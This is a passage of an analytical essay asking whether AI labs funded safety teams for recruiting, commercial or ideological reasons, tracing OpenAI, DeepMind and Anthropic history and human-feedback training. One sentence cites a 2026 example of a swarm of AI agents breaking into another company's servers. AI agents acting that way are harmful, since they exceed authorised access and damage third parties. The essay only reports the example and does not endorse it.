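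Bengio also used the letter to recruit, inviting readers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. LawZero answers to "no shareholders" and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. OpenAI had made much the same offer in 2015. Bengio evidently expects this offer to attract some researchers, though his letter doesn't state how many have accepted.

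### Reading backwards from 2026

Bengio's own career is a good reason not to assume that researchers in 2016 felt as he did ten years later, when he was urging people to give up their jobs over AI safety. For years, he writes, he minimized his colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a safety team might not have impressed him much in 2016.

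The staff have changed too. OpenAI had about 55 people in the summer of 2017, while Anthropic now has more than 2,500, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (2026). Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An interviewer asked one candidate how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another candidate admitted online that they wouldn't be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching for these interviews.

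OpenAI's first recruits couldn't have expected to make that much money, so they may have cared more about the mission than the average employee does now. They also had less reason to fear AI. The standard example of a misbehaving agent in 2016 was a boat going round in circles, while in 2026 it was a swarm of agents breaking into another company's servers. The first difference would make the recent departures understate how much safety mattered to the first recruits, and the second would make them exaggerate it. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

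Leaving is also easier now than in 2016, when a researcher who wanted to work on safety at a lab building AGI had two obvious choices, DeepMind and the newly founded OpenAI. Since 2021, researchers unhappy at OpenAI have been able to go to Anthropic and do similar work for good pay. The same amount of worry would therefore lead to more resignations in 2024 than in 2016.

The departures that began in 2020 can help explain why OpenAI set up a safety team only if Altman and Brockman anticipated them in 2016. They might have guessed that worried researchers would leave a careless lab, but in the emails that have become public, neither writes that a safety team would prevent this. By 2021 they had seen researchers leave, so the departures are more useful for explaining why a lab would keep or expand a safety team after Anthropic's founding than why OpenAI created one.

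## What a recruiting motive means for explanations by commercial demand

Product demand can't easily explain a safety team at OpenAI in 2016, when it had nothing to sell. But if Altman and Brockman set up the team partly to help with hiring, they were still responding to a market, the one for machine learning researchers. There are three reasonable views of whether this rescues the claim that commercial demand drove safety research:

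- It does, because the labs paid for safety to win a market contest.
- It doesn't, because researchers had to care about safety before a lab could attract them with it, and ideas made them care.
- Both causes were necessary, and competition multiplied a concern that it hadn't created.

### Paying for safety to win a contest

On the first view, a lab that funds a safety team to keep its researchers from leaving for Google is responding to commercial pressure. A restaurant does the same when it raises its cooks' wages because a rival has opened next door, even though no diner asked for the raise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) treats hiring this way. It lists three corporate incentives for safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Under reputation, it puts attracting talent next to attracting customers.

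A recruiting motive supports an explanation by commercial demand better for DeepMind than for OpenAI. Google presumably expected to make money from machine learning eventually, so DeepMind's researchers were an input to a business. OpenAI competed fiercely for staff too, but it was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. Cathedrals also compete for organists, and few people would say that commercial demand drives church music, so competition for staff isn't enough to show that commercial demand drove OpenAI's work.

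A company whose customers want a reliable chatbot loses sales if its safety research fails, but a lab that uses safety to recruit is harmed only if researchers become disillusioned. The lab therefore has a reason to fund whatever work researchers respect, whether or not any user would benefit.

### Demand that depends on what researchers believe

In the recruiting explanation, labs wanted safety research because the researchers they hoped to hire wanted it. Economists call this derived demand, as when builders want bricks because people want houses. The recruiting motive would give labs a commercial reason to build safety teams, but it wouldn't explain why researchers were already concerned about safety.

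Under the break-even condition described earlier, a safety team doesn't help a lab hire if no researcher cares about safety, however hard the labs are competing. Something outside the hiring market had to make researchers care, as it did with Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna before either lab was known to have a safety team.

One objection is that this argument would also rule out most ordinary commercial demand, because almost all demand starts with wants that the seller didn't create. Umbrella makers didn't make people dislike rain, for example, but selling umbrellas is still a commercial business.

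The objection succeeds if the question is why a lab paid for a safety team, since hiring would be a commercial reason. But people often use the commercial claim to suggest that companies would have funded this research even if nobody had ever argued that AGI might be dangerous. Product demand could support that suggestion, because a customer can want a chatbot to follow instructions without having heard those arguments. A recruiting motive can't, because without the arguments there would have been few worried researchers to recruit.

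Labs can also create some of the concern about safety that they later have to satisfy. An engineer might have joined OpenAI for its computers and started worrying after talking with Dario Amodei. OpenAI would then have had a reason to keep its safety team that it wouldn't have had without the team.

### Concern multiplied by competition

The third view combines the other two. In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer gets a discount on workers who share its mission, and that discount doubles when they have strong outside offers. Suppose, adapting this loosely, that eight researchers would each accept $100,000 less a year to work at a lab with a safety team if other employers were competing for them, and $50,000 less if none were. The lab would save $800,000 a year with competition, just enough to cover the invented cost of a two-person safety team, and $400,000 without it. If none of the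 eight cared about safety, the lab would save nothing in either case.

Competition could therefore decide whether a lab has a safety team, but only by making an existing concern about safety more valuable. It would then make no sense to ask what percentage of the team came from markets rather than ideas, just as it makes no sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length.

The timing doesn't show which of the two led to the teams, because both changed before the teams appeared. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, OpenAI began competing with DeepMind for staff in late 2015, and the first sign of a safety group at DeepMind dates from 2016.

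Ideas probably produced some of the commercial pressure too. Worry about who would control AGI helped create OpenAI, which made the competition for researchers fiercer.

This view is coherent, but neither the emails nor the surveys show a lab creating or enlarging a safety team because hiring was hard.

### Removing one cause at a time

Another way to compare the explanations is to remove one possible cause and ask what each would predict if everything else stayed the same.

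| What is missing | Recruiting, strong form | Recruiting, weak form | Conviction | Researchers and donors | Product demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' concern | No team | A smaller or shorter-lived team | A team that is hard to staff | No team, unless donors insist | A team of ordinary engineers |
| Competition for staff | No team | A smaller or shorter-lived team | Same team | A team only if researchers or donors have some other leverage | Same team |
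| Founders' conviction | Same team | Depends on the lab's original reason | No team | A team, after more persuasion | Same team |
| Expected products | Same team, if the lab still wants to build AGI | Same team, unless products were the original reason | Same team | Same team | No team |

The "if" in the bottom row matters. A company that only wants profits would have no reason to recruit researchers, or to fund safety research to attract them, unless it expected to sell products. OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI whether or not they could sell it, so their demand for researchers didn't depend on customers in the same way.

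The closest real case to the bottom row is OpenAI in 2016, which had a safety team but no product. This is evidence against product demand as the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because OpenAI's founders may privately have expected to sell something one day. By September 2017 they were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of the lab.

Comparing Facebook's AI lab with DeepMind gives a rough test of whether the founders' convictions mattered. Both labs had rich owners and competed for many of the same people, but only DeepMind had a team devoted to the risks of AGI. DeepMind's founders feared AGI, while Facebook's Yann LeCun did not. If competition for staff were enough to produce a safety team, Facebook should have had one too. But two labs are a very small sample, and DeepMind's talk of AGI probably attracted more researchers who took its dangers seriously.

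DeepMind's early years are a partial test of the other two rows. Its founders were already worried about safety in 2010, when fewer researchers shared their fears and OpenAI did not yet exist to compete for their staff. DeepMind then had no visible safety group for about six years. That fits the view that the founders' conviction was not enough without researchers' concern or competition for staff. It also fits Shane Legg's plan to leave most safety work until AGI was closer.

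### Who chose the research

The explanations also predict different ways of choosing research problems. A lab that funds safety research to attract researchers would let them choose their own problems, because that freedom is part of what it offers them. A lab that funds the research to improve products would have managers choose problems that bother customers and drop those that don't make money.

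Leike's account of his work at DeepMind sounds like the former. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he picked his research directions by asking which approaches could scale to AGI and beyond. He said DeepMind was pursuing several approaches to safety in parallel because nobody knew which would work.

However, a founder who feared AGI would also have hired people like Leike and let them choose what to work on. That freedom is evidence that product demand did not drive the work, but it does little to show whether the labs built safety teams to recruit researchers or because their founders feared AGI.

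### The paper that two rivals wrote together

The human-feedback project that OpenAI and DeepMind announced in June 2017 is a good test case, because it began as safety research and later became part of a product. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned people's choices between video clips into rewards with a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. The reward predictor gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, and the estimated chance that the person prefers the first clip is

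P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the clips score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person picks the first one is 73%. When the person picks the other, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of that choice. The researchers trained three predictors and asked people mainly about clips on which their predictions differed, so that each answer would be more informative.

Agents trained with 700 human judgments per task nearly matched conventional agents, which could see the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games took about 5,500 judgments, and the results were more mixed. The researchers estimated that 5,000 judgments would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a game cost about $25.

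Christiano and colleagues gave both safety and practical reasons for their work. They cited Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger that an AI system's objectives won't match people's values, and wrote that handling goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" (reinforcement learning).

The project's origins suggest that researchers chose it. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, before he worked at OpenAI. He has said that most researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that would come up if it worked. He considered simulating the human feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing. He doesn't mention any customer or executive asking for the work.

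Three of the six authors, including Legg, were at DeepMind, and the paper thanks both labs for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration." Eighteen months earlier, Altman had complained that DeepMind was cornering his recruits at a conference. A company that expected the method to become valuable in its products would hardly have developed it with its closest competitor.

The two labs also shared credit for the collaboration, which fits poorly with the idea that each used safety to look better than the other. Leike and colleagues said instead that they worked together because safety research had to be open and collaborative so that good practices would spread as widely as possible. Founders or researchers who cared about the problem itself would be expected to give that reason.

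The labs' joint paper doesn't rule out a recruiting motive. It could make both labs more attractive than employers without safety teams, and researchers like being free to work with friends at other labs. A lab that wanted to keep Christiano and Amodei happy would also have agreed to the collaboration.

### How the method reached customers

Christiano tried human feedback on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to continue with that version. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team to work on language models. Amodei has since said that the whole reason for scaling these models up was that the existing ones weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback. If so, safety research helped create OpenAI's product before that product had generated any demand for such research. But Amodei now runs a company that sells such models and presents itself as careful,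 so he has an interest in remembering it that way.

OpenAI needed the method for its product because GPT-3, the language model it began selling access to in 2020, had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what users ask. OpenAI paid people to write good answers to customers' requests and to rank the model's own answers. The model then learned from the rankings much as the 2017 agents had learned from choices between clips. OpenAI was testing the resulting models, called InstructGPT, with customers by January 2021 and made them the default a year later, more than four years after the paper with DeepMind. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

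The commercial case for alignment was now easy to see. OpenAI's hired raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3, and concludes that spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than building larger models, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution." Customers had also begun to influence what the researchers measured. Standard academic tests focused on tasks like classifying text and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers did, while 57% was brainstorming and open-ended writing.

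ChatGPT, which used the same approach, followed in November 2022. The human judgments for an Atari game had earlier cost about as much as a restaurant meal. By February 2024, the data company Scale AI was approaching $1 billion a year in revenue from supplying data for techniques such as human feedback, according to Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* (2024).

Christiano thinks that other people would have developed training with human feedback once it mattered commercially, and that his team just developed it earlier. If so, product demand would eventually have been enough by itself. A critic replied that ChatGPT owed most of its success to human feedback, yet the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up the method by then was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. The critic's evidence suggests that the demand went unmet until people with other motives supplied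 the method, though other companies may have been working on it in private.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on the original human-preferences research. By the time they left OpenAI, it was turning that research into a product, so losing safety researchers also meant losing people who knew how to improve what it sold. This makes recruiting hard to separate from product demand from about 2021, though the two were still clearly distinct in 2016.

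### Usefulness as a filter

*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient about the AI products of 2023, argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise." It compares human feedback to the focus groups that companies have long used to design products, and doubts it is a coincidence that the main alignment methods are so good for business.

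The history of human feedback can be explained without assuming that anyone disguised their motives. Safety researchers proposed several methods for their own reasons, and companies later put the most effort into those that improved their products. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, for example, proposed debate between AI systems. Debate and human feedback came from the same small group, but only human feedback was soon useful to customers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor human feedback over debate for that reason.

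They also counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback, 4% were about AI systems that seek power, and none were about controlling systems that developers can't trust. The count leaves out unpublished work, but it is roughly what one would expect if the companies had begun choosing safety research for its commercial usefulness.

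Interpretability is harder to explain by commercial demand. It made up 24% of the papers, although Delaney and colleagues thought few customers would notice progress on it. They suggested impressive results might help with hiring, because technical people can appreciate them. But they also noted that Anthropic had written most of the papers, so the emphasis might reflect that company's values and history instead.

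### When every motive counts as commercial

A determined defender of the commercial claim could call all these motives commercial. Human feedback pleased customers, interpretability pleased recruits, and safety pleased donors, as the $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy shows. On this view, if Legg wanted safety research because he feared extinction, he was spending his company's money on something he valued. If Facebook had no safety team, it must have decided that one wasn't worth the cost.

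At that point the claim fits every lab, with or without a safety team, so no evidence could count against it. It also no longer explains why DeepMind had a team and Facebook didn't.

Careful work can drift in this direction too. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that business incentives increasingly shape what AI companies study. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as misinformation, medical uses and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They suggest that companies avoid studying or publicizing problems that could hurt sales. That may well be true, but customers would presumably like fewer hallucinations, so demand could also lead companies to do more of this research. If profit can explain both why companies do research that would improve a product and why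 they don't, we need separate evidence of which incentive they followed.

Such evidence could exist. For example, a company might have shelved a study after its lawyers read it, or asked its alignment team to fix whatever customers complained about most. The claim about recruiting also needs to be precise enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "OpenAI's leaders expected a safety team to bring in or keep capabilities researchers worth more than the team cost." The claim that OpenAI had commercial reasons for its safety team could hardly be false if donations, goodwill and the founders' peace of mind all count as commercial.

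The opposite claim, that ideas drove safety research, is just as easy to stretch to fit any case. Every customer, recruit and founder acts on some belief, so a defender could trace even Scale AI's revenue back to somebody's idea. To be testable, that claim also has to name the people and the ideas. One testable version is that OpenAI would have had no alignment researchers in 2017 if Amodei and Christiano had never come to believe that advanced AI might be dangerous. That would be false if Altman or Brockman was already looking for someone else to do alignment research.
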